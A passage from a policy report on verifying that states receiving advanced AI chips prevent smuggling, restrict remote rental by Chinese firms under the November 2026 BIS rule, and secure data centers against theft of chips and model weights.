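The calculation covers only chips on the register. If a country imported 60,000 chips but registered only 50,000, inspectors could find all 300 chips in their sample even if smugglers had already taken the 10,000 unregistered ones. Malaysia could not yet run a meaningful test like this because it has no import records.

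The supplier therefore has to compare the register with sellers' records before drawing the sample. Resellers make this difficult because Nvidia may know only the first buyer, and chips can reach China "from our customers' customers' customer", as Jensen Huang told the senators. CNAS recommended that BIS require a notification for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Those notifications would show which chips ought to be on a country's register.

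Inspectors also have to draw the sample from individual serial numbers across the whole country. Smugglers may take whole racks, and in that case inspectors who visit four racks of 72 chips and find all 288 have made only four checks, far short of the target of 300. Finding all four racks intact rules out only losses above about 53 percent.

Announcing a visit gives an operator time to borrow chips or bring them back from another site. Some notice is unavoidable, since inspectors need visas and an escort. They can still withhold the serial numbers they plan to check until they reach the building, and visit several sites on the same day so that an operator can't show them the same servers twice. Inspectors should also read each serial number from the running machine, because a smuggler can stick a label from a missing chip on a broken one.

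If an operator refuses entry, inspectors should count every chip they meant to check there as missing until they see it. Otherwise a smuggler would do better to refuse inspections than to allow them. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, and the uncertainty that followed has lasted more than a year.

Finally, a sample shows only what was true at the time of the visit. An operator can ship chips abroad the week after, and one who expects no inspection for a year has plenty of time to do so. Inspectors therefore have to return at irregular intervals.

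A register would also help officials trace smuggled chips found abroad. With a Malaysian register, officials who found a rack in Shanghai could have looked up its last declared address the same day. Over time, officials could also estimate what share of diversion a country detects. If foreign investigators traced 40 smuggled racks to a country that had already reported ten of them missing, its detection rate would be about 25 percent. This assumes that the racks investigators find are typical of those they don't, which may not hold if careful smugglers hide both their exports and their customers.

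### Checking a chip's location over the network

Network checks could help verify chips' locations between visits. A trusted server sends a short message to a chip, the chip replies using its secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

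Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, since a slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, puts the method's precision at tens to hundreds of miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Johor from neighboring Singapore or to identify a building.

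A smuggler can take a chip offline. Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that this would raise an alarm because the chip would stop reporting its location. He expects faking locations on a large scale to be very difficult. His first point is persuasive if most legitimately held chips stay online. But some secure facilities have good reasons to keep their computers off outside networks, and inspectors would have to visit those in person.

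Location checks and inspections work well together. If 49,000 of a country's 50,000 registered chips respond from the right area, inspectors can concentrate on the 1,000 that don't. They should still sample some of the others, in case someone has found a way to fake the responses.

Policy has moved more slowly than the technology. Burga says advanced chips can support delay-based checks with their existing functions. In the abandoned AI Diffusion rule, BIS suggested the method for some approved companies. Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). That announcement does not establish how many chips use the technology or whether it can withstand a determined smuggler, so a supplier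 should test it before relying on it.

At the time of the hearing, Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported in November that lawmakers planned to attach export control bills to the annual defence legislation. Burga would rather reward companies than compel them. He proposed letting a company in a high-risk country import only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, but 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. A supplier could give states a similar choice between location checks and more frequent visits.

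Some governments will object that these checks are intrusive. A single simple timing message reveals only a broad area and no private data, as Burga points out, but whoever sends messages to every chip in a country for a year will learn roughly where its computing power is, how much it has and when parts of it go offline. A defence ministry might reasonably want to keep that from even a friendly foreign government.

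Governments may also worry that location checks are a first step toward remote control. Burga's proposal gives them some reason to worry, because it also covers chips that slow down or lose their operating licence if someone moves them to a forbidden country. If a state's hospitals depended on such chips, a foreign regulator or a software fault could disrupt care.

The supplier could address much of this concern by running the timing servers jointly with the host state, receiving only the serial numbers of chips that fail the check, and promising in writing not to use the system to disable chips. Some governments will still refuse, and they should be able to earn promotion through more inspections, though at greater cost to both sides.

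### How a record should count

When audits have measured a state's losses, the supplier should use the percentage of chips lost to judge whether the state is ready for promotion, and the number lost to decide how large its next cap can safely be. A state with 500,000 chips that loses 0.5 percent has lost 2,500, while a state with 2,000 chips that loses 5 percent has lost 100. The larger state probably has better controls, but its losses do more harm.

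Old losses should eventually stop counting, or a state would have no reason to reform. But the supplier can't clear a state after one year without reported losses, because cases take so long to surface. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, BIS blacklisted it in late 2026, and the case is still open. A reasonable rule would date each loss from when the chips disappeared, keep it on the record for five years, and treat the most recent two years of the record as provisional. Random audits matter most for those two years, since they can find losses before any prosecutor does.

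Government involvement should weigh much more heavily than private crime. Every large importing country will have some smugglers, so a few lost servers are weak evidence about its government. But if senior officials helped to divert the chips, the supplier can no longer trust the register, the customs data or its inspectors' escorts. One proven case of this should be enough to block promotion, however low the measured loss. A single customs officer taking a bribe should not be enough, especially if his own government finds and prosecutes him.

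The supplier needs strong evidence before it accuses a government of complicity. It would be justified in investigating if a state-owned company bought the chips or a minister knew the importer, but neither fact would prove complicity.

States should get credit for cases they uncover themselves, or they will be reluctant to investigate. Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, four months before the joint check with BIS. A state also shouldn't lose credit because a case stalls abroad. Singapore's home affairs ministry says American authorities did little to help its inquiries, especially about Supermicro, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

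If a state reports that 200 chips have disappeared, the supplier should still count them in the state's loss rate, because they may be training models in China regardless of who reported them. But the report should improve the supplier's view of the state's enforcement, particularly if officials recovered some of the chips or closed the smuggling route. A state that reports the loss before anyone asks should be closer to promotion than one where foreign inspectors discover the same loss. A government could try to exploit this by announcing trivial cases, so the supplier should base the credit on how many chips the investigation accounted for.

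## How can cloud customer checks be verified across a whole country?

Inspectors could find every chip in a random sample at its declared address and learn nothing about who was using it. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over a network without the chips leaving the building. A state with no recorded chip diversion can therefore still supply large amounts of computing power to companies that are not allowed to buy the chips.

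For years, Chinese companies openly used Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent, a much larger company, agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, from a provider in Japan for $1.2 billion. Both arrangements were legal under American rules at the time.

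ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. In April, before it changed its model, it had put the overall share at more than a third, so these figures are rough. The rented chips are also highly concentrated, with three data centers in Johor, Malaysia, holding about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

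### What a provider has to find out

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a Malaysian cloud provider for 2,000 H100s for a year. The provider first has to establish the customer's identity. It can get the registration papers from the official register instead of from the customer, confirm that the person signing the contract has the authority to sign, and check that the money comes from the company's own account. These checks catch invented companies, but a prohibited buyer can pass them by using a real company it set up last month.

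The provider then traces ownership and control up to the ultimate parent. Checking shareholdings isn't enough, because a Chinese firm could direct the company through a large loan or a right to appoint its directors. BIS expects providers to look for direct and indirect control as well as ownership. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the November 2026 rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

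Even if Singaporeans own and run the company, it may be acting for someone else. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can apply when the customer trains or helps to train models for a company from a restricted country, or provides models to it. Read literally, this could cover a French developer that rents chips in Malaysia and sells its model to a Chinese bank. Detecting such arrangements is probably the hardest part of the check, since the customer's papers can all be genuine and the only record of the arrangement may be a contract that the provider never sees.

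The provider should also ask what the customer plans to do with the computing power and judge whether the plan makes sense. A company with four employees and no products, for example, should have a good explanation for why it needs 2,000 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends getting written statements of intended use, including whether the customer will train models, and adding rights to audit the customer and end the contract.

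Once the customer starts work, the provider can compare the customer's use with the plan. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud providers already measure use for billing and can cut a customer off. Without reading the customer's data, the provider can notice when a company that asked for occasional simulations has run every chip at full power for three months. Login addresses are weaker evidence because a customer in Shanghai can use a virtual private network to appear to be in Singapore.

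Finally, the provider has to keep dated records of what it checked, repeat the check when the customer's ownership changes, and report suspicious cases. Without these records, an auditor would have to rely on the provider's own account of its checks.

### How the duty reached foreign data centers

The idea of requiring such checks came from banking. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for companies that rent out enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models.

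In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report any that trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have required customers to get an export licence before renting chips, and it would not have covered a Malaysian company that rented out its own hardware.

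In May 2026 Tan still described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel". This was partly because BIS had said in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover rented computing capacity (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The House of Representatives twice passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act to change this, but neither became law.

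BIS acted without the statute in November 2026. Its rule works mainly through chip sales, requiring a seller to find out whom the data center serves before shipping. If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority for parts of the rule, foreign providers might no longer have to answer the seller's questions. A host state's own law on customer checks would survive such a ruling, which is one reason for a supplier to ask the state for such a law.

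### The data-center control in detail

A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries more than 12 million aggregate TPP. 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five racks of 72 B200s would exceed this limit, by National Law Review's calculation. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, it was renting about seven times the limit. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, but it has not said what factors it will weigh, according to Legal 500.

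The rule adds together the computing power at "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as one system. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings and renting all of them to a Chinese company.

The law firm WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that all covered companies receive at a site, while Katten, another law firm, advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. The difference matters because if BIS counted each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 750 H100s in the same building without a licence. The safer reading is that BIS adds their use together.

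#### When the provider won't answer

BIS expects sellers to obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and to be able to hand it over. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore gain nothing by not asking, and a provider that wants more chips has a strong reason to keep good records.

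The presumption is less effective against a provider that already has all the chips it needs. A later switch to prohibited use also needs authorisation, even if the operator had no part in the original sale, and sellers making unlicensed shipments must warn recipients of this, as National Law Review (2026) reports. But BIS can't learn from a warning when a switch happens, so somebody still has to check the provider's customers after delivery.

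#### Recommender systems

No licence is needed if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. The system may not generate new text, images or other content, and the supplier has to send BIS details of the arrangement.

This could become a large gap. According to ChinaTalk, DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single technology company with a short-video platform, and that company is probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs recommender systems, but it also develops large AI models and could use the same chips for both. A provider that sees only the number of chips and hours can't tell which of the two ByteDance is running. To verify the exemption, an inspector would need to examine the software the customer runs, and the provider would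 have to keep the exempt chips separate from the rest.

It is also unclear how long the exemption lasts. Katten points out that another passage of the rule lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence.

#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that already provided covered amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens to an operator that applies on time but gets no answer. A host state should not lose credit because an operator that applied on time keeps serving a customer while BIS decides.

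### How to stay under the limit

The threshold applies to a site or a group of linked sites. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s, one fewer than the number that exceeds the limit, at each of four unlinked sites:

4 × 757 = 3,028 H100s

None of the four providers would be over the threshold, and none might know about the other three.

A separate test covers some of these cases. BIS now says that a 2023 control already applied wherever a company from a restricted country was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of the center's total computing power. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told operators in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, so Nvidia seems to have had a similar threshold in mind. The table applies both tests to one Chinese customer.

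| H100s at the site | H100s the customer rents | Share of the site | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 757 | 76 percent | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 757 | 38 percent | No | No |
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 49 percent | Yes | No |

The half-share test catches small sites that mainly serve one Chinese company, and the threshold catches large rentals at very large sites. But neither would catch a customer that rents 757 H100s at each of four sites with 2,000 chips each.

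The gap at four sites is modest. 3,028 H100s have less than 60 percent of the TPP of INF Tech's chips, if those were B200s, and Tan judges that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt frontier models but far too few to train new ones. Chips at separate sites are also less useful for training one large model, because they have to exchange data constantly, but they are quite suitable for running finished models or many small experiments. But at 40 sites, the same customer could have about 30,000 H100s.

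Lowering the threshold would help, but only if it were lowered a lot. Tang and Tran report that experts suggested the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the amount officials want to detect if a customer can split its work across ten clusters. To detect 12 million TPP split ten ways, officials would need to hear about rentals of 1.2 million TPP, or roughly 76 H100s, an amount that many universities and start-ups rent.

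A national supervisor could use the lower figure, 76 H100s, for reports and keep the higher one for licences. If every provider in the country reported the owners of customers renting more than 76 H100s, the supervisor could see that four rentals belonged to the same group. No single provider or chip seller can see this, and BIS could see it only if it had every provider's customer list. Customers could still split their rentals between countries, so supervisors would need to share names.

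### Turning a company's duty into a condition on a state

A provider can earn trust through its own good record, but a state can earn promotion only if its government makes sure that every provider does the checks, including reluctant ones. BIS can't easily do this from Washington because, according to US government audits that Tan cites, it already struggles to police hardware exports.

The supplier could ask for seven things. The figures in the table are examples.

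| Condition | What would count as passing | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The law covers all providers, resellers and brokers of advanced compute | Any lawyer who reads the text |
| Supervisor with inspection powers | Unannounced visits to a third of providers each year | Visiting officials who join some inspections |
| Company ownership register | Correct owners for 95 of 100 companies chosen at random | Auditors who compare it with bank and tax records |
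| Coverage of national compute | Supervised operators hold 95 percent of registered chips | Auditors who use the chip register |
| Independent audits | Auditors recheck random customer files every year | The supplier, which sees the results |
| Test applications | Providers detect 90 percent of disguised customers | Joint teams from both governments |
| Penalties | The supervisor punishes every serious failure within a year | Published decisions |

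The law should let providers give customer information to the supervisor. Otherwise a privacy law could prevent an honest provider from answering a chip seller's questions, and BIS would presume wrongdoing. Inspectors should also be able to copy records and suspend accounts, because a customer can finish its work while officials are still requesting records.

A national ownership register saves every provider from investigating the same shell companies, but it covers only companies formed in that country. The Singaporean customer in the earlier example would not appear in a Malaysian register. Providers should therefore have to refuse any large customer whose owners they can't identify, wherever it is registered.

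Coverage is easy to calculate once a country knows where its chips are. If supervised operators hold 92,000 of its 100,000 registered chips, coverage is 92 percent. The other 8,000 may belong to banks or universities that use the chips themselves. Such owners can still rent out spare capacity, so they should at least have to declare whether they do. Malaysia can't yet calculate its coverage. Its planned disclosure law would identify the largest data center customers, but somebody would still have to find out who owns those customers.

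#### Why paper audits need test applications

An auditor can choose customer files at random, trace the owners again and compare each contract with the billing records. The supervisor should choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on the provider for future work has a reason to be lenient. Even a strict auditor can repeat the provider's mistake if both rely on the same false documents.

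Test applications avoid this problem because the inspectors know the right answer. They set up a company whose hidden owner is in a restricted country, give it a plausible business and apply to a provider for 1,000 H100s. A good provider finds the owner, or refuses because it can't identify one. The inspectors withdraw the application before any work begins.

If inspectors make 30 test applications and providers detect 27, the detection rate is 90 percent. With so few tests, the true rate could be from about 73 to 98 percent, so a supplier should not treat 87 percent as failure and 90 percent as success. Combining the results of several years would be better. The tests should also vary in difficulty, because providers that easily spot a Chinese parent company may miss a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese client.

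Test applications need a legal basis, since inspectors would be giving false information to companies. Officials from the supplier state should help design the tests because the host government has mixed motives. Tan says that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, and a local operator could lose its largest customer if checks are strict. A supervisor under pressure to protect those contracts could send tests so easy that every company passes.

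Penalties must be large enough to matter to such an operator. A fine of $1 million would be less than a thousandth of the value of Tencent's Japanese deal. The supplier should check what happened after each serious failure, including failed tests, and whether any fine exceeded what the provider earned from the customer.

A supplier should judge a state's supervision from November 2026, when BIS first stated its position clearly. BIS claims that its half-share test has applied since 2023, and it encourages companies that broke it to come forward. But Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data center deals "contestable". Many providers reasonably relied on the older opinions that renting out computing power was not an export.

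### Objections to national supervision

Providers may object that customer lists are business secrets. A Malaysian provider that gives a server maker the names of customers renting its chips may be revealing its best customers to a firm that could sell to them directly. The national supervisor could solve most of this problem by inspecting the files itself and giving the seller a certificate that the checks meet the standard. BIS would have to agree that such a certificate resolves a seller's doubts, which a host government could propose in its comments on the rule.

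Surveillance of lawful users is a more serious problem. Tang and Tran warn that finding one customer behind many small accounts could require providers to compare payment details, access times and patterns of work across accounts. Researchers and start-ups would face much of this intrusion, although the rule is not aimed at them. Some of the experts they consulted replied that a well-chosen threshold would affect only large, expensive clusters.

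That reply works for the 12 million TPP threshold but less well for a reporting line of 76 H100s. For these smaller rentals, the supervisor could limit the harm by collecting only owners' names, chip numbers and dates. It should ask about the work itself only when it has specific grounds for suspicion, and it should delete lawful customers' records after a fixed period. These limits would let some disguised customers through, but that seems better than monitoring everyone's research.

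Small providers may also struggle with the cost. A company with 500 chips can't employ a team to trace shareholders through five countries. Tan warns that such burdens could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. Exempting small providers would be a mistake, because prohibited customers would go to them. It would be better to reduce the work for small rentals and let providers use a government service for ownership searches. A fee on large rentals could pay for that service.

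Finally, a Malaysian provider could complain that its American competitors face lighter rules. American-owned data centers in Johor are exempt from the licence that Malaysian-owned ones need, and the remote-access control does not cover data centers inside the United States, as National Law Review points out. If a provider in Johor turns away a Chinese company, that company could, for now, rent the same chips in Virginia.

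ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this gap. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly preferred to rent outside the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside it. Rentals in Virginia may therefore worry the US government less, but that gives Malaysia no reason to accept stricter rules than Virginia has. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals in both places. Until American providers have to check their customers too, other governments can reasonably ask why they should supervise such checks.

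## Which data-center security conditions should count toward a state's promotion?

Customer checks keep prohibited companies from renting chips, but they don't stop anyone from breaking in. A thief might want the chips, the weights of a model running on them, or a customer's data, such as a hospital's patient records.

An inspector can detect a stolen chip by its empty slot, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so checking a random sample of chips would not reveal the theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, notes that developers invest hundreds of millions of dollars in frontier weights, yet a thief can easily use a stolen copy. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that the thief would be able to abuse the model almost without restraint.

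Model weights are easier to protect than ideas about how to build a model. Weights can take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and it is hard to copy them out unnoticed. Some of the ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Many of them are in the developer's own documents and its employees' heads, where a host state can do little to protect them, so protecting them would be a poor condition for promotion.

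Security requirements should depend on what a data center holds. One that runs only open models still has to protect its chips and its customers' data, but it doesn't need to keep the model weights secret, because anyone can download them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

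| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that the levels are based on a list of 38 ways to attack a system, with estimates of which attackers could carry out each one. (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.) A supplier could therefore specify a level instead of asking for "rigorous" security.

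The latest work on the highest security level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its design has no network connection to the outside world. The weights sit in enclaves that run only pre-approved code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so an intruder who had defeated every other defence would still need a long time to copy the weights out. The same limit could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

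No state could meet this standard soon. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they warn that nobody can add the necessary buildings and chip features at short notice. Some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect their chips against physical attack. The drafters also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

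### What BIS asked of operators in 2025

The AI Diffusion rule contained the most detailed security requirements that BIS has set for data centers abroad. They applied to validated end users, the companies BIS would have approved in advance. BIS started with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and added its own requirements.

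It banned windows in the core server areas and required either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to detect tampering with the chips, plan each shipment with the chip provider, and report thefts within 30 days. That deadline is slow, since smugglers can move chips out of a country in days.

The staff rules were based on work history, not nationality. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

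BIS also required operators to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment made by companies from restricted countries.

The weights of the most advanced models had to be on devices that no other organisation used. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. If an interface was fast enough to leak all of them within six months, it had to be a narrow one, such as a service that only returns a model's answers. For a model of one terabyte, the dividing line is

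1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This is slower than most home internet connections, so almost any interface with many users would have needed the extra protection.

Operators had until January 2026 to put the main requirements in place, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), but BIS had abandoned the rule by then. In November 2026 it removed both the approval programme for data centers and the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight report. The factors BIS has named for its current reviews of applications from the five listed countries concern the state's export controls and cooperation, not the security of its data centers.

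### Safeguards at Gulf data centers

Most public information about security at Gulf sites comes from the companies themselves. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that a spokesperson for the Emirati company G42 described its security measures as "gold-standard" in October 2025, when the company was trying to persuade the United States to let it own advanced chips. G42 has locked down its sites and uses only Western hardware, to avoid a Chinese backdoor. It also keeps its computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, so that an attacker can't reach the servers through a poorly secured camera.

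These are sensible precautions, but Semafor reports no independent test of them. G42 also cited encryption that meets the American standard FIPS 140-2. The SL5 draft specifies the newer FIPS 140-3 for connections between sites, so even good commercial practice is some way from the highest level.

The American conditions are mostly secret. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which people familiar with the deals declined to describe, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing details such as guard schedules would help intruders. But the United States could safely publish the security level it requires and the number of sites that have met it.

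The UAE also shows how hard it can be to separate an operator from its government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. A promise by G42 to resist pressure from the Emirati security services would therefore mean little on its own. The United States doesn't try to keep the chips from those services anyway. Mondaq reports that the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces are among the agencies that can receive them without a licence.

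### What only the state can promise

BIS recognised in October 2024 that an operator's promises might not be enough. The first version of its approval programme allowed American officials to inspect the site, according to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. They would also assess whether the host country had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A supplier could replace such general assurances with specific conditions. The figures in the table are examples.

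| Risk | What an operator can do | Possible condition on the state |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected sites | Pass a security test | Independently tested sites hold 90 percent of the country's advanced compute |
| Official demands for data or weights | Encrypt them and challenge unlawful demands | A court approves every demand, and the state reports the number each year |
| Seizure of chips | Protect the encryption keys and alert the supplier | A binding promise not to seize chips, with disputes going to arbitration |
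| Restricted-country equipment outside the building | Remove such equipment from its own site | None of it controls the network links or power supply of tested sites |
| Staff with hidden loyalties | Check sanctions lists and past employers | Officials complete background checks on 95 percent of staff with unescorted access within 60 days |
| A breach | Detect it and report it to the authorities | The state tells the supplier and affected customers within 72 hours of the operator's report |

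The share of compute in tested sites is the easiest of these conditions to measure, once a country has a chip register. As with lost chips, the supplier should look at the number of chips outside tested sites as well as the share. If a country with 500,000 chips had to keep 90 percent of them in tested sites, up to 50,000 could still be in untested buildings.

#### Access by the host's own government

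RAND's security levels describe how well a site withstands an attacker, but a host government can order the operator to give it access. A site that could keep out foreign spies may therefore offer little protection against its host government.

A supplier can't reasonably ask a state to give up all legal access to data. The United States itself has such access under its Cloud Act of 2018, which requires American technology companies to hand over customer data subpoenaed in a criminal investigation, even if they store it abroad. Semafor reports that the UAE and other countries saw this as a threat to their control over their own data. A fair condition would require the state to get a court order and let the operator tell the customer about the access after a fixed period.

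An intelligence service might not go through a court, though, so a report of zero demands would not rule out a secret break-in. Encryption on the chip helps only partly, because commercial designs are not designed to resist physical attacks and a government could take a server to its own laboratory. A supplier that distrusts a host's intelligence services should not rely on a promise. It is safer to let the state have chips but keep the most valuable weights elsewhere. Since BIS dropped its control on weights, where to keep them has largely been up to the companies that own the models.

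#### Seizure

BIS wanted operators to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", but a private guard can't lawfully turn away police with a warrant. A government could seize more chips in a day than smugglers could move in a year. The operator can make the stored weights unreadable by destroying its encryption keys, but the government would still have working chips.

The state should therefore make the promise in a treaty or a law that also covers state-owned companies. If an operator goes bankrupt and its lender seizes chips pledged as collateral, the state should also make sure that they go only to a buyer the supplier would accept.

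A supplier can check the wording of this promise immediately but can't verify that a future government will keep it. The chips' main protection is the consequences of breaking the promise, such as losing future shipments and technical support. The supplier should require the promise but not treat a signature as evidence of good conduct.

#### Networks, power and staff

An operator can remove Huawei equipment from its own building and still depend on a telephone company that uses it. If the operator encrypts its traffic properly, that company can see little of the content, but it could cut the connection. Foreign equipment in a power grid poses a similar risk of a cutoff. A supplier should therefore look only at the links and power feeds that serve the data centers. Asking a country to rebuild its whole telephone network would mostly be a demand for political alignment. To address the risk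 of a cutoff, the supplier could accept a second network route and a test in which the site runs for a day on its own generators.

Operators need the state's help with background checks because they can't search police or intelligence files. If an applicant leaves a job with the Chinese military off his CV, a company may never find out. But a government that runs the checks could also use them to place its own agents in the building. The supplier could audit a sample of the background-check records. Because these contain private information about employees, it should see only what it needs to confirm that the checks took place.

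#### Breaches

As with prosecutions, a low count of breaches may only mean that nobody was looking. A better measure is how long the state takes to notify the developer after an operator reports a possible breach, and officials can test this with an exercise. They should agree beforehand on when to start counting. If they count only from when investigators are certain a breach occurred, a state could take months to tell a developer that someone may have copied its model without that delay being counted.

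### Certificates and tests

A certificate records that an assessor found the right controls in place at the time of the assessment, while an adversarial test, in which hired experts try to break in, shows whether the controls work. For example, an assessor might read a contract that promises a guard within 15 minutes, but a tester can set off the alarm at three in the morning on a public holiday and time the response.

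In 2025, BIS required an outside assessor to attest to an operator's compliance every year. One of the controls it added, CA-8(3), requires testers to try to get past a building's physical barriers. A supplier could go further by placing a worthless file the size of a model's weights on the servers and asking the testers to copy it out.

One failed attempt to breach a site is weak evidence that the site is secure. A team that would succeed in a quarter of its attempts would still fail three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or 42 percent. Excluding a success rate of 25 percent or more at 95 percent confidence would take 11 consecutive failures. Testing a single site that often would be disruptive, so the supplier could combine results from across the country. Any site that a team breaches should stop counting toward the tested share until its operator has fixed the weakness and the site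 has passed another test.

What a test shows also depends on how capable the testers are. A three-month test by a team of ten can give a supplier some evidence of whether a data center would withstand criminals, but very little of whether it would withstand a state that spends $1 billion on an attack. Tests and certificates also do little good if failure has no consequences. RAND's study of how governments enforce security in sectors such as nuclear power and health care treats requirements, verification, enforcement, leadership and institutional capacity as separate elements of a working system.

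### Why strict standards can favour American providers

Much of the cost of security is fixed. If meeting a standard costs $10 million a year, a provider with 100,000 chips pays $100 per chip and one with 1,000 chips pays $10,000.

The 2025 rule added other disadvantages for local companies. The yearly assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud service at FedRAMP High. A Malaysian testing company with no American client would have had no way to qualify as an assessor. Perkins Coie adds that both the owner and the operator of a data center needed approval. A start-up that rented space would have needed its landlord to get approval too, unlike a large American provider that owned its buildings.

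This was partly deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment reported that US officials wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers for AI in other countries, and warned that the rule might reinforce the belief that Washington wanted to entrench American companies' dominance. There is a security argument for relying on large providers, since they can afford specialists and have more experience of serious attacks. But a supplier that believes this should be willing to test every provider's security and judge them all by the results.

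A state could meet a condition on tested sites by letting Microsoft or Amazon host nearly all its chips. The chips might be safe, but the state's own companies would gain nothing. To avoid this, the supplier could accept local testers who pass the same examination as American ones, help pay for first tests, and let several small companies share one secure building. As with customer checks, the supplier should not exempt small providers if their sites hold valuable model weights.

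### Does the United States meet its own standard?

There is little public evidence that American data centers meet the higher levels. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might be doing some SL4 work. This was one person's guess, and security may have improved since. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level, which would be unnecessary if American companies had already reached it.

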